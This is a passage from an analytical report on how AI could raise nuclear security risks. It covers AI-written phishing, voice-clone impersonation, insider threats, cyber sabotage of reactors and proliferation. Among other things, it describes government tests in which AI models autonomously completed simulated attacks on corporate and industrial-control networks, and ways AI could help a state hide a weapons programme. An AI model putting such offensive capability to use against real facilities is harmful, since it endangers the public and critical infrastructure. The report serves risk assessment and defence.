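The evidence on phishing is much stronger. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked on a link. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails that an AI system researched and wrote without human help got 54%, the same as emails written by human experts. The system therefore offered no uplift in quality over an expert, but it did the work at a fraction of the cost, which matters most to an attacker who could not have hired one.

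Voices are no longer a reliable sign of identity either. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. Criminals already exploit this kind of mistake. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

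The Arup employee could do all the damage from a desk. Nobody at a well-run nuclear site can hand over plutonium that way, because moving it takes several people, physical keys and paperwork that others check. A click on a link may compromise an office computer, but the attacker would still be far from gaining access to a vault or a reactor's protection system. The volunteers in the phishing study also had no special reason to be careful, and nobody has published comparable figures for vetted nuclear staff. Those staff may do better than 54%, but they are busy and get a lot of email, and a security clearance doesn't necessarily make them good at spotting fakes.

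An impostor could more realistically aim for information. Someone who sounds like a colleague might learn a transport date or the name of the person on duty, and each answer makes the next call more convincing. Case Lackner and Kara also warn that AI could help an adversary pose as a trusted supplier. Suppliers are probably easier to imitate than colleagues, since plant staff may never have met them, and some will be small firms with little security.

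An impostor can also get hired. In June 2025 US prosecutors said that North Korean workers with stolen or false identities had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies, and that workers in one scheme had taken export-controlled data from a defence contractor. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes North Korean operatives who used its Claude models to pass technical interviews and do the work, although they apparently could not write basic code or professional English unaided. This approach would not work for guards or reactor operators, who have to appear in person with documents that the state has checked. It could work at a software supplier that hires remotely, and such a supplier may have legitimate access to a plant's computers.

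### Could AI give an insider missing expertise?

Most insiders know one part of a facility well. A cleaner may enter rooms without understanding the equipment in them, and an accountant may understand the inventory without having handled the material. These gaps provide some protection, and operators deliberately widen them by giving people only the information their jobs require. A model that explained the rest of the plant would weaken that protection without anyone having to recruit or deceive an employee.

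An insider could also make better use of a model than an outsider could, because an employee can give it internal documents and check its guesses on site. An insider using a model to falsify data would also know what normal data looks like.

There is little direct evidence that AI would make insider threats worse. No public study compares what nuclear employees could do with and without an AI model. The closest real example is the North Korean case, where AI let people do skilled work that was apparently beyond them. But that was ordinary software work, for which public training data is plentiful, and an interviewer or manager showed them what success looked like. Knowledge of a particular nuclear plant is scarcer. It is also unclear whether a lack of expertise stopped many insiders in the past. Smirnov needed no help to steal uranium, and whoever damaged the Doel turbine evidently knew how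 to do it.

An insider who consults a commercial model also risks detection, because the developer may keep the conversation and notice it. Pasting restricted documents into an outside service is a security breach that the employer can look for. If the insider runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the developer can't see the conversation, but the documents still have to leave the site. The possibility that AI could make up for an insider's missing expertise is more worrying in principle than its possible use in recruitment, because it requires no willing stranger or risky approach, but there is also the least evidence for it.

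### The UK's official assessment

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. In *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, Pashby (2026) reports that the register identifies both risks at civil nuclear sites. The 2025 edition had separate entries for conventional attacks and cyberattacks on these sites. In 2026 the government moved the cyber risk into an entry called "malicious attack: civil nuclear", which is grouped with threats from states.

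A combined entry suits insiders, who may use a computer, a tool or both. The claim that AI makes insiders more dangerous has less official support than the headline suggests. The sentence on AI that Pashby quotes from the register is about cyberattacks, which AI can automate and make easier to attempt. The remark that a person with legitimate access can do real damage comes from Rob Demain, the head of a cybersecurity firm that sells protection against such threats. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) also gives cyberattacks as its example of how AI affects the risks, and does not mention AI-assisted recruitment there.

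The scenario in the civil nuclear entry is fairly mild. EDF, the French-owned operator of Britain's nuclear power stations, pointed out to Pashby that it involves disruption while investigators confirm that critical systems are unaffected, but no safety risk. A suspected insider can cause similar disruption in practice, since a plant may have to stop and check everything that person could have touched. However, the scenario should not be read as an upper limit. According to the UK government's guide, each entry describes the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and the government estimates the likelihood of malicious acts over only two years. Ministers also leave the most sensitive risks out of the public version, and details of insider weaknesses at nuclear sites would be obvious things to omit.

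### Defences against insiders

Defence against insiders usually starts with vetting. Employers and security services check identity, criminal record, finances and associations before granting access, and repeat some checks later. For its most sensitive jobs, the US Department of Energy also requires yearly medical and psychological assessments and random drug tests. But vetting mainly reveals a person's past. Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor who had passed a security check and worked in sensitive parts of the Doel plant, left in 2012 to fight in Syria. Nothing links him to the sabotage two years later. An AI-assisted recruiter would also most likely approach people after they had passed vetting, so repeat checks and attentive managers matter more for preventing recruitment than stricter entry checks.

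Two-person rules require a second authorised person to be present for sensitive work, close enough to see what the first is doing and knowledgeable enough to recognise a wrong action. Like other layers of protection, the two people need to be independent of each other. But they may be friends or share a grievance, and Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that insiders never conspire. AI adds a weakness where the second person approves something remotely, because an impostor can use a cloned voice to give approval over the phone. A cloned voice can't substitute for physical presence, so operators should be reluctant to replace that presence with a call or a message.

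Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one person can both do something harmful and hide it. For example, the employee who handles material should not also keep the records that would show a loss. This works against an insider with a very capable AI model, because the model can explain the accounting system but cannot give the insider permission to alter it. It works less well if managers give employees broad computer privileges for convenience, which is fairly common in offices.

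Staff also have to be willing to report what they notice, and some may fear losing their clearance if they report an odd approach. The fear is worse for someone who chatted with a friendly "recruiter" for three weeks before becoming suspicious. If managers punish that person, the next person in that position will keep quiet. In the invented figures above, raising the chance of a report from 0.05 to 0.20 cuts the recruiter's prospects by three-quarters, which more than offsets the effect of an AI model that is twice as persuasive.

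Case Lackner and Kara recommend AI tools that detect phishing emails and stronger insider threat training that covers AI chatbots. But training people to spot fakes has a poor record. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through eight months of simulated phishing. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The result may not apply to nuclear staff, but more convincing fakes seem unlikely to make the training more effective.

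Dragos and the Office for Nuclear Regulation list deepfakes, meaning synthetic voices and video of real people, as a risk to the civil nuclear sector in 2026. They advise fixed identity checks because staff may no longer be able to trust a voice or video call. Following a fixed procedure is easier than spotting a fake, since an employee who always rings back on a number from the site's own directory does not have to judge whether the caller sounded real. The rule has to cover calls that appear to come from senior managers too, because they are the people an impostor would most want to impersonate.

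Finally, operators can use AI to monitor their own staff. These systems learn each employee's normal behaviour, such as which doors they use and which files they open, and flag departures from it. They could catch an insider who acts too gradually for a human supervisor to notice. But malicious insiders are so rare that most of the people flagged would be innocent.

An innocent employee who is investigated may become resentful, and resentment is one of the motives security managers worry about. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues found in *Stripped of Agency* (2021) that monitored workers were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct, though fair treatment reduced the effect. They did not study nuclear workers, who might mind monitoring less because they accept searches and cameras as part of the job. Staff are more likely to tolerate a system that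 logs access to a vault than one that reads their messages or guesses their mood. European Union law already bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and it is debatable whether site security would count as safety.

Broad monitoring raises security concerns as well as privacy ones. A system that records which employees are in debt, unhappy or behaving oddly also identifies the people most worth recruiting. An adversary could use those records to choose whom to approach if they stole them or if one of the system's administrators was the insider. Limiting monitoring to sensitive rooms, materials and systems gives up some chance of early warning, but it avoids compiling such a list.

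## Could AI-assisted sabotage cause a radiation release?

Computers control much of the equipment in a nuclear plant, so a saboteur might be able to attack the plant from another country. AI models became much better at hacking in 2026. But someone who breaks into a nuclear company's network must still complete several more steps to cause a radiation release, and AI helps more with some of them than others.

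### What lies between a hacked computer and a release

A nuclear operator's office network carries email, personnel records, contracts and engineering documents. It connects to the internet, and criminals attack it for the same reasons they attack any other company's network. Operational technology is the separate set of computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. Someone who controls only the office network can steal documents and stop people from working, but cannot operate that equipment.

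Operators try to keep plant systems separate from outside networks. The most sensitive systems may have no outside connection at all, which engineers call an air gap. Others have a one-way link that lets data out but not in, so managers can monitor the plant but not change anything. IAEA guidance on computer security applies the graded approach, with the strictest rules for the systems that matter most to safety. Isolation is never complete, because staff and contractors still have to bring in software updates, spare parts and test equipment.

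A reactor also has a protection system, separate from its ordinary controls, that shuts it down if temperature, pressure or another measurement leaves the permitted range. In many older plants this system uses analogue circuits, which have no software to hack. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction if the power fails. An attacker who disrupts the ordinary controls is therefore much more likely to cause a shutdown than an accident.

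A reactor still poses some danger after shutdown because its fuel keeps producing heat. The heat output is about 6% of its full level just after shutdown and roughly 0.5% a day later. For a large reactor with a full heat output of 3,000 megawatts, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, so cooling has to continue for days. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted. Plants have backup pumps, diesel generators and batteries to prevent this, and a containment building to hold in radioactive material if the core is damaged anyway.

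To cause a large release, a hacker would have to disable the cooling and its backups, and keep them disabled while trained operators tried to restore them. False readings could confuse and delay the operators, but they can check separate instruments and work some equipment by hand.

### How far past intrusions got

Most publicly known intrusions at nuclear operators got no further than the office network. In December 2014 hackers stole reactor blueprints, electrical flow charts and employees' personal details from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, South Korea's state-run operator. They demanded that the company close three reactors, but it kept them running. *Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector*, a Chatham House paper (Dias, Hakmeh and Messmer, 2024), reports that one of the hackers' goals was to undermine public trust in the safety of nuclear power. The South Korean government said the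 hackers had not reached any control systems.

In 2019, information-gathering malware was found at Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear power plant. A plant official first denied the reports and said a cyberattack on the control systems was impossible. A day later, the operator confirmed that the malware had infected a computer on the administrative network, which it said was isolated from the critical network. Isolation apparently worked in both cases, but the evidence comes from operators and governments with an interest in reassuring the public.

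Intruders have occasionally got further. In 2003 the Slammer worm got past the office network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, even though it was spreading across the internet at random. It entered through a consultant's infected device and disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The consequences were trivial because the reactor was already shut down for repairs and the operators had an analogue backup for the display.

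Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by making them spin too fast. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. There was no known harm to the public. Natanz is not a reactor, and each centrifuge contains very little uranium. Stuxnet shows that software can reach isolated control systems and break nuclear equipment, but its makers had years to prepare and detailed knowledge of their target, and they did not have to defeat a reactor's cooling systems.

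Even ordinary infrastructure has been hard to damage permanently. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a Russian military attack on Kyiv's power system as the first known blackout caused by code. Power returned within hours, and the attack did no lasting damage. Reactors have layers of safety systems that power grids lack, so they would presumably be even harder for a state's hackers to damage.

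The public record of cyberattacks on nuclear plants is incomplete. In 2016 Yukiya Amano, then the head of the IAEA, told Reuters that a cyberattack had disrupted a nuclear power plant two or three years earlier. He did not name the plant but said it had not needed to shut down. Nuclear Engineering International reports that one expert believes the industry may have had up to 50 cyber incidents involving control systems, though nobody can verify this estimate. Operators can keep a small incident quiet, but a large release would be hard to hide because instruments in other countries would detect it, as Swedish ones did after Chernobyl. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that no cyberattack has caused a large release.

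### Chatham House's judgement

Dias and colleagues see only a "small possibility" that a cyber operation would cause a meltdown or a significant release of radiation, because plants have redundant safety features such as backup cooling. An earlier Chatham House report, *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, 2015), also treated the risk as remote.

This judgement is probably right, but the paper offers little support for it. It gives no probability, and its source for the safety features is the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Also, a backup that runs the same software as the main system is not independent of it, because one flaw could disable both. Dias and colleagues themselves report that plants have been adding digital equipment, including off-the-shelf software, and that this has introduced new vulnerabilities. A plant that replaces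 analogue safety equipment with digital can still be very safe, but its operator has to make sure that the backups do not have the same weaknesses.

The paper is much less reassuring about ordinary cybersecurity. The nuclear industry started addressing it late, partly because it assumed that its strong physical security and rare control software were enough. It also learns slowly from other industries and discloses little about its own incidents. Regulators can have trouble forcing improvements. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation repeatedly flagged the Sellafield nuclear waste site before prosecuting its operator, which pleaded guilty in June 2024 to cybersecurity offences covering four years. The regulator said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the failings.

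Dias and colleagues focus mostly on lesser harms, including stolen information, loss of access to monitoring software, and shutdowns. Even without a radiation release, a shutdown could hurt people by making the electricity supply unreliable. This could disrupt transport and government, and people could die if hospitals were affected. Grid operators keep enough spare capacity to cope with the sudden loss of one large power station, so the public would not normally notice a single reactor stopping. The danger comes from losing several at once. Baylon told IEEE Spectrum, according to WORLD's *Nuclear plants vulnerable to cyber attack*, that an attack that took two or three plants offline could cause major blackouts in the United States, and that France could suffer more because it depends so heavily on nuclear power.

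British official planning has also concentrated on shutdown. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an entry from an earlier edition of the National Risk Register, describes an attack that could require a controlled shutdown of a nuclear power station as a protective measure, with a temporary loss of supply to the grid. An attacker could cause such a shutdown without tampering with the reactor. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline closed its main fuel pipeline for several days after criminals attacked its business computers, because it could not be sure how far they had got. A nuclear operator with the same doubt might stop a reactor.

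### What the 2026 tests measured

These assessments of nuclear cyber risk largely predate a sharp rise in AI capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures part of this rise by having models attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours.

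In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

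The two versions succeeded three and six times, but ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still appear about a quarter of the time. The longer-term trend is much better evidence. AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks, and rates each task by how long it would take a human expert. In February it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend substantially, though AISI says it is unclear whether the faster pace will continue.

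AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", matters more for sabotage because it includes operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

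After this result, we can no longer assume that AI models can hack websites and offices but cannot cope with industrial equipment. It does not show that they could attack a nuclear plant successfully. In AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending and that lacks the usual defensive tools, and it is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A nuclear plant adds further obstacles, including control systems that may have no outside connection, safety circuits without software, and operators who can intervene.

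Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, argue that tests now probably need active defenders because AI has become too capable for simpler tests. They add that tests with defenders cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI also plans to add defenders to its tests. Filling the other gaps would require tests on a realistic copy of a plant's control and safety systems, and any government that ran such a test would have good reasons to keep the result secret.

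The tests can also understate the danger. AISI limited how much computing each model could use, and found that recent models in particular do better with more. A capable attacker would work alongside the model and could take over whenever it got stuck. Developers have also released stronger models since May.

Access to these abilities is likely to spread. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier. AISI cautions that they may not match the frontier's more recent jumps as quickly. If they do, a dangerous ability would be widely available within months of its first tests. Operators would then have very little time to upgrade equipment, which may need a safety review before it can be changed.

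### The forecast to 2028

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to have been used in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Milmo, 2026, *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*). Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. On the British government's scale for such judgements, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%.

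The forecast covers hospitals, airports, food companies and banks as well as the power stations that newspapers mentioned, so one successful attack on any of them would make it true. It also concerns criminals who want money, and they have no use for a radiation release. For nuclear plants, the forecast is mainly a reason to expect more attacks on office computers, and perhaps precautionary shutdowns.

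The NCSC's reasoning may matter more for nuclear plants than its headline. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as arguing that AI lets attackers find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on an enormous scale, but has not invented new kinds of attack. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, reports the NCSC's more specific prediction that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure.

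Nuclear plants run for decades and contain plenty of old technology. Dias and colleagues say the sector's weaknesses include software that its makers no longer update and "security by obscurity", the hope that a rare control system is safe because few hackers know it. Obscurity offers less protection if an AI model can quickly work out how unfamiliar software operates. But public sources don't reveal everything about a custom-built system, and an attacker who guesses wrong on a live system may alert the operator.

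In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected a growing divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. It judged there was a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40–50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences did not improve. Neither forecast predicts a radiation release, and both are judgements by officials who can see classified evidence but whose job includes persuading companies to spend more on security.

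### Compromised suppliers

An air gap does not keep out a component or software update that someone tampered with before delivery, because the plant installs it itself. The plant can test what it receives, but tests are best at finding faults that somebody thought to look for. Davis-Besse was an accidental case of an outside contractor bringing in something harmful.

A single supplier may also serve many plants. Compromising that supplier could help an attacker stop several reactors at once, which would make blackouts a serious possibility. Within one plant, it could affect both a main system and its backup if both contain the supplier's parts. Operators can reduce this risk by buying from different suppliers, although two suppliers may use the same software library.

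AI could help attackers find flaws in suppliers' products, but it could also help suppliers find and fix those flaws first. Who benefits more probably depends on the supplier. A large engineering company can have a model check its software before every release, but a small firm that makes one specialised sensor may have no security staff, and its customers may take years to install a fix.

New reactor designs make the problem harder in some ways. Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build partly in factories, will use more standard software than older plants. Some designs would let staff control several reactors remotely, which often rules out an air gap. Dias and colleagues point out that parts may come from so many companies that it would be hard to guarantee the security of every part, and that some of these reactors will go to countries with less cybersecurity expertise.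 But engineers can design security into a new reactor from the start, whereas most existing plants had to add it later. Only five small modular designs were operating or under construction in early 2024, so regulators still have time to influence the rest.

### Cyberattacks that support a physical attack

Hackers may be more dangerous when they support a physical attack than when they act alone. Computers now play some part in detecting, delaying and responding to intruders. Dias and colleagues warn that a combined cyber and physical attack could overwhelm a small operating staff or create a diversion that lets someone reach nuclear material. Cyberattacks could therefore aid theft as well as sabotage. Dias and colleagues focus mainly on war, but think that a criminal group could exploit the same weakness.

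People on site can also do things that software cannot, such as tampering with a safety circuit that has no software to hack. Attackers who get that far need a cyberattack only to gain a few more minutes, rather than to defeat every safety system.

A combined cyber and armed attack may be where AI would help a terrorist group most. Few groups have ever had both armed members and skilled hackers, and an AI model could supply some of the missing hacking skill. But the two parts of the attack have to work at the same moment, on systems the group has had no chance to practise on. If the hackers are detected early, the guards will be ready for the armed attackers. Guards also train for failed cameras and radios, because this equipment sometimes breaks down anyway. There is no public record of such an attack on a nuclear site, and AISI's tests do not cover one.

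### Which outcomes become more likely?

Invented numbers can illustrate how AI could affect the outcomes differently. Suppose a hacking campaign has a 0.2 chance of getting into an operator's office network and stealing data. If it succeeds, it has a 0.02 chance of reaching and disrupting the control systems, which would shut the reactor down. If it does, it has a 0.001 chance of then defeating the independent safety systems and the operators. Now suppose AI doubles the first chance and triples the second, but does not help with the third.

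| Invented case | Data theft | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.000004 |
| With AI help | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.000024 |
| With AI help, and backups that share a flaw | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |

With AI help, the chance of a release rises sixfold but is still only about 1 in 42,000. In the last row, a shared flaw raises the chance of defeating the safety systems from 0.001 to 0.05, which makes a release fifty times as likely. On these assumptions, whether the backups are independent matters far more than how good the attacker's AI model is.

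There is strong evidence that AI makes data theft more likely. Hackers have already stolen data from nuclear operators, and models completed a simulated attack on a corporate network more often than any other simulated attack. Stolen documents could also help attackers choose targets and plan, which are the tasks where nuclear experts expect AI to be most useful to them.

Shutdowns also become more likely, though the evidence is weaker. The result on Cooling Tower suggests that models are starting to handle industrial systems. An operator may also shut down a reactor merely because it cannot rule out an intrusion. The table excludes these precautionary shutdowns, which could easily outnumber the others.

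By making hacking easier, AI must raise the chance of a radiation release somewhat, because every route to a release by computer starts with an intrusion. But no published test has measured whether AI can help attackers defeat the safety systems that would also have to fail. The most capable attackers are states, and a state that wants to harm a rival can usually do so without spreading radiation across borders. The danger is greater where something else has already weakened the safety systems. At Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, for example, the war has repeatedly cut off outside power, leaving cooling dependent on diesel generators.

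## Could AI help a state or group acquire nuclear weapons?

Acquiring a nuclear weapon takes more work than stealing from or sabotaging an existing facility. A terrorist group has to steal or buy nuclear material, while a state can build plants to make its own. The state then needs people who can run the plants and turn the material into a weapon, and it has to keep the programme going for years without other governments discovering and stopping it. AI might help a state with both expertise and secrecy.

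### Who would gain most?

Bajema and Zarka (2025) drew on a year of interviews, a survey and a workshop with weapons experts for *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They sum up the nuclear findings as "efficiency, not accessibility", meaning that AI may speed up an existing programme but can't produce weapons-usable material for people who have none. Many of the experts also remarked that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers.

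AI could matter most to states that have enough money and industry to start a nuclear weapons programme but too few experienced people to finish it quickly. The states best able to use AI may need it least. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce nuclear fuel from start to finish but have not built weapons. Politics holds these states back more than a lack of expertise does. A very poor state would gain little from AI because it could not afford the necessary plants.

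Bajema and Zarka's experts expected the largest gains to go to well-resourced states, which can build custom AI systems and train them on classified data. These states may gain the most in efficiency, but if a state would have acquired nuclear weapons anyway, AI has not created a new nuclear power. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to how much proliferation AI causes.

### Could AI replace scarce experts?

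Allison and Herzog think large language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff a weapons programme has traditionally required. In the worst case, they write, frontier systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. This could happen even if nobody builds a model for this purpose, because companies make more money if their models are good at mathematics, coding and science in general, and some of that ability carries over to nuclear work.

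The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more sceptical. By Allison and Herzog's account, he argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it. They compare these people to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone force. The comparison slightly overstates how easily a nuclear programme could absorb AI, because a drone pilot can crash ten cheap drones and learn from each one, while a secret nuclear programme gets far fewer attempts.

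Bajema and Zarka raise a different problem, the limited data available for training. AI systems learn best from many relevant examples, and the best examples in this field are classified. A general model may fill the gaps with plausible errors, which a team without experts would struggle to notice. A state with a few good specialists could check the answers, so AI would be more useful for helping a small team of specialists do more than for replacing them.

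### The reply from tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the classic paper on why information alone is not enough to build nuclear weapons. It argues that developing them also depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but that words, equations and diagrams don't capture. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because almost nobody learns it from written instructions. If every weapons designer died without training a successor, later builders would have to reinvent much of the work.

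Their best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists were excellent and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on it.

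Michael Dennis adds more cases in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in a CIA journal. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982, with little effect on how fast it built its own. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Its staff could read everything the first laboratory at Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed.

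None of these cases is conclusive. The Soviet Union also had to create a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which could account for much of the four years. Livermore's designers were trying something new, which partly explains their failures. The Pakistani case rests on news reports, as Dennis says. Together, though, the cases make it hard to believe that good documents remove most of the work. They also show that the obstacle is temporary, since all these programmes eventually succeeded. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will make it slower and more expensive, with more early failures.

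An American experiment in the 1960s suggests otherwise. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to see whether they could produce a credible design from unclassified information. They produced a design, but only on paper, the stage that depends most on textbook physics rather than practical skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

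The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a bigger obstacle to a state that wants a dependable arsenal than to terrorists who have already stolen material and would accept a crude weapon. Such terrorists would still have to find people with practical skills while hiding from the police. But the main reassurance about terrorist groups is that nuclear material is hard to get, and AI does little to change that.

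### What survives a model that can reason, simulate and tutor?

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". AI affects knowledge that nobody has yet made explicit very differently from knowledge that cannot be made explicit.

Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down, or because those who did kept it secret. A model that reasons well might work out part of it from general science and engineering. A model acting as a tutor can also answer questions, notice misunderstandings and suggest why something failed, which only an experienced person could do in 1995. This part of the tacit-knowledge argument has weakened the most, though a tutor's advice depends on how well the learner describes the problem, and beginners often leave out the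 detail that matters. The British programme is another reason not to expect too much from a tutor, because it had people with first-hand experience and still had to relearn a good deal.

Weapons laboratories have relied on simulation for decades, so it is less of a breakthrough than it sounds. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American designers, who insisted that their enormous computer programs still required human judgement. Dennis reports that 10–30% of American nuclear tests served to check the programs' predictions rather than a particular weapon, and that designers were often pleased with a result within 25% of the prediction. It took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and the United States had only about 50 people at that level even at the height of the Cold War.

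A state that has never tested a nuclear weapon has no test results of its own. An AI model could write simulation software and run thousands of variations, but it could not determine which of them matched reality. The state could find out by carrying out a test, but that would reveal the programme to the world.

Manual and industrial skill is the part of a nuclear weapons programme that AI affects least. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can record what experts know and suggest fixes when something goes wrong, but they say it cannot replace a technician's dexterity or ability to improvise. Before 1991, Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed but still had to spend time learning to operate it. An AI model with a camera feed might shorten the learning, but people would still have to practise, and some practice uses up material that a programme can barely produce.

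This protection can also weaken. Dennis points out that copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Bajema and Zarka expect a similar change if AI becomes much better at controlling robots. It will probably come first in ordinary manufacturing, which has paying customers, and only slowly in work that nobody does outside a weapons programme.

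No published study has compared how quickly people learn practical nuclear skills with and without an AI model. Governments test some models for weapons knowledge, but a model's correct answer is not evidence that the person asking could do the work.

### How AI could help a state keep a secret

Dennis values tacit knowledge largely because acquiring it takes time, during which other governments can discover the programme and respond. AI could therefore make a programme less likely to be discovered by shortening it. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders have a 15% chance of discovering a secret programme each year. An eight-year programme would escape discovery 27% of the time (0.85^8) and a five-year programme 44% of the time (0.85^5), even if the state was no better at hiding it.

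AI might also help a state hide a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog expect computer simulation to replace some experiments that outsiders could observe. They also expect automated manufacturing to let states make parts that they would otherwise have to buy from suppliers subject to export controls. Bajema and Zarka add that AI could help a state obtain goods covertly or produce false credentials. No public case shows a state using AI in this way, although the most successful attempts would remain unknown.

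Turning nuclear material into a weapon is already hard to observe because it can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore concentrate on the production of the material, which needs large facilities or gives off traces that instruments can detect. AI doesn't remove those physical signs. A state with a very good AI model would still need buildings, electricity, raw uranium and several hundred people who keep the work secret.

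How well others can detect a nuclear programme also affects which strategy a state chooses. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging, hiding and sprinting. A state that hedges builds up legal civilian technology and puts off the decision about weapons, one that hides builds weapons in secret, and one that sprints races openly to finish them. A state that thinks detection has become weak may move from hedging to hiding. A government could therefore try to hide a programme even if AI only appeared to make hiding easier.

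### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog turn this contest into a mathematical model. One index, *P*, stands for a proliferator's ability to evade detection, which rises with AI, 3D printing, simulation software and other technologies that make a weapons programme easier. The other, *D*, stands for the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to find a programme. The units are arbitrary. *P* starts at 20 in 2025 and *D* at 50, because experts generally agree that detection is currently ahead. The Relative Advantage Index is the difference:

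index = *P* − *D*

It starts at −30, and a positive value means that the proliferator has the advantage.

*P* follows an S-shaped curve that climbs quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling of 120. Allison and Herzog consider three initial doubling times: three years ("Limited AI"), 25 months ("Disruptive AI") and seven months ("Transformative AI"). *D* rises in jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. The revelation of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, for example, led to broader inspection powers for the IAEA. In the ordinary case, *D* gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 more in year 7.

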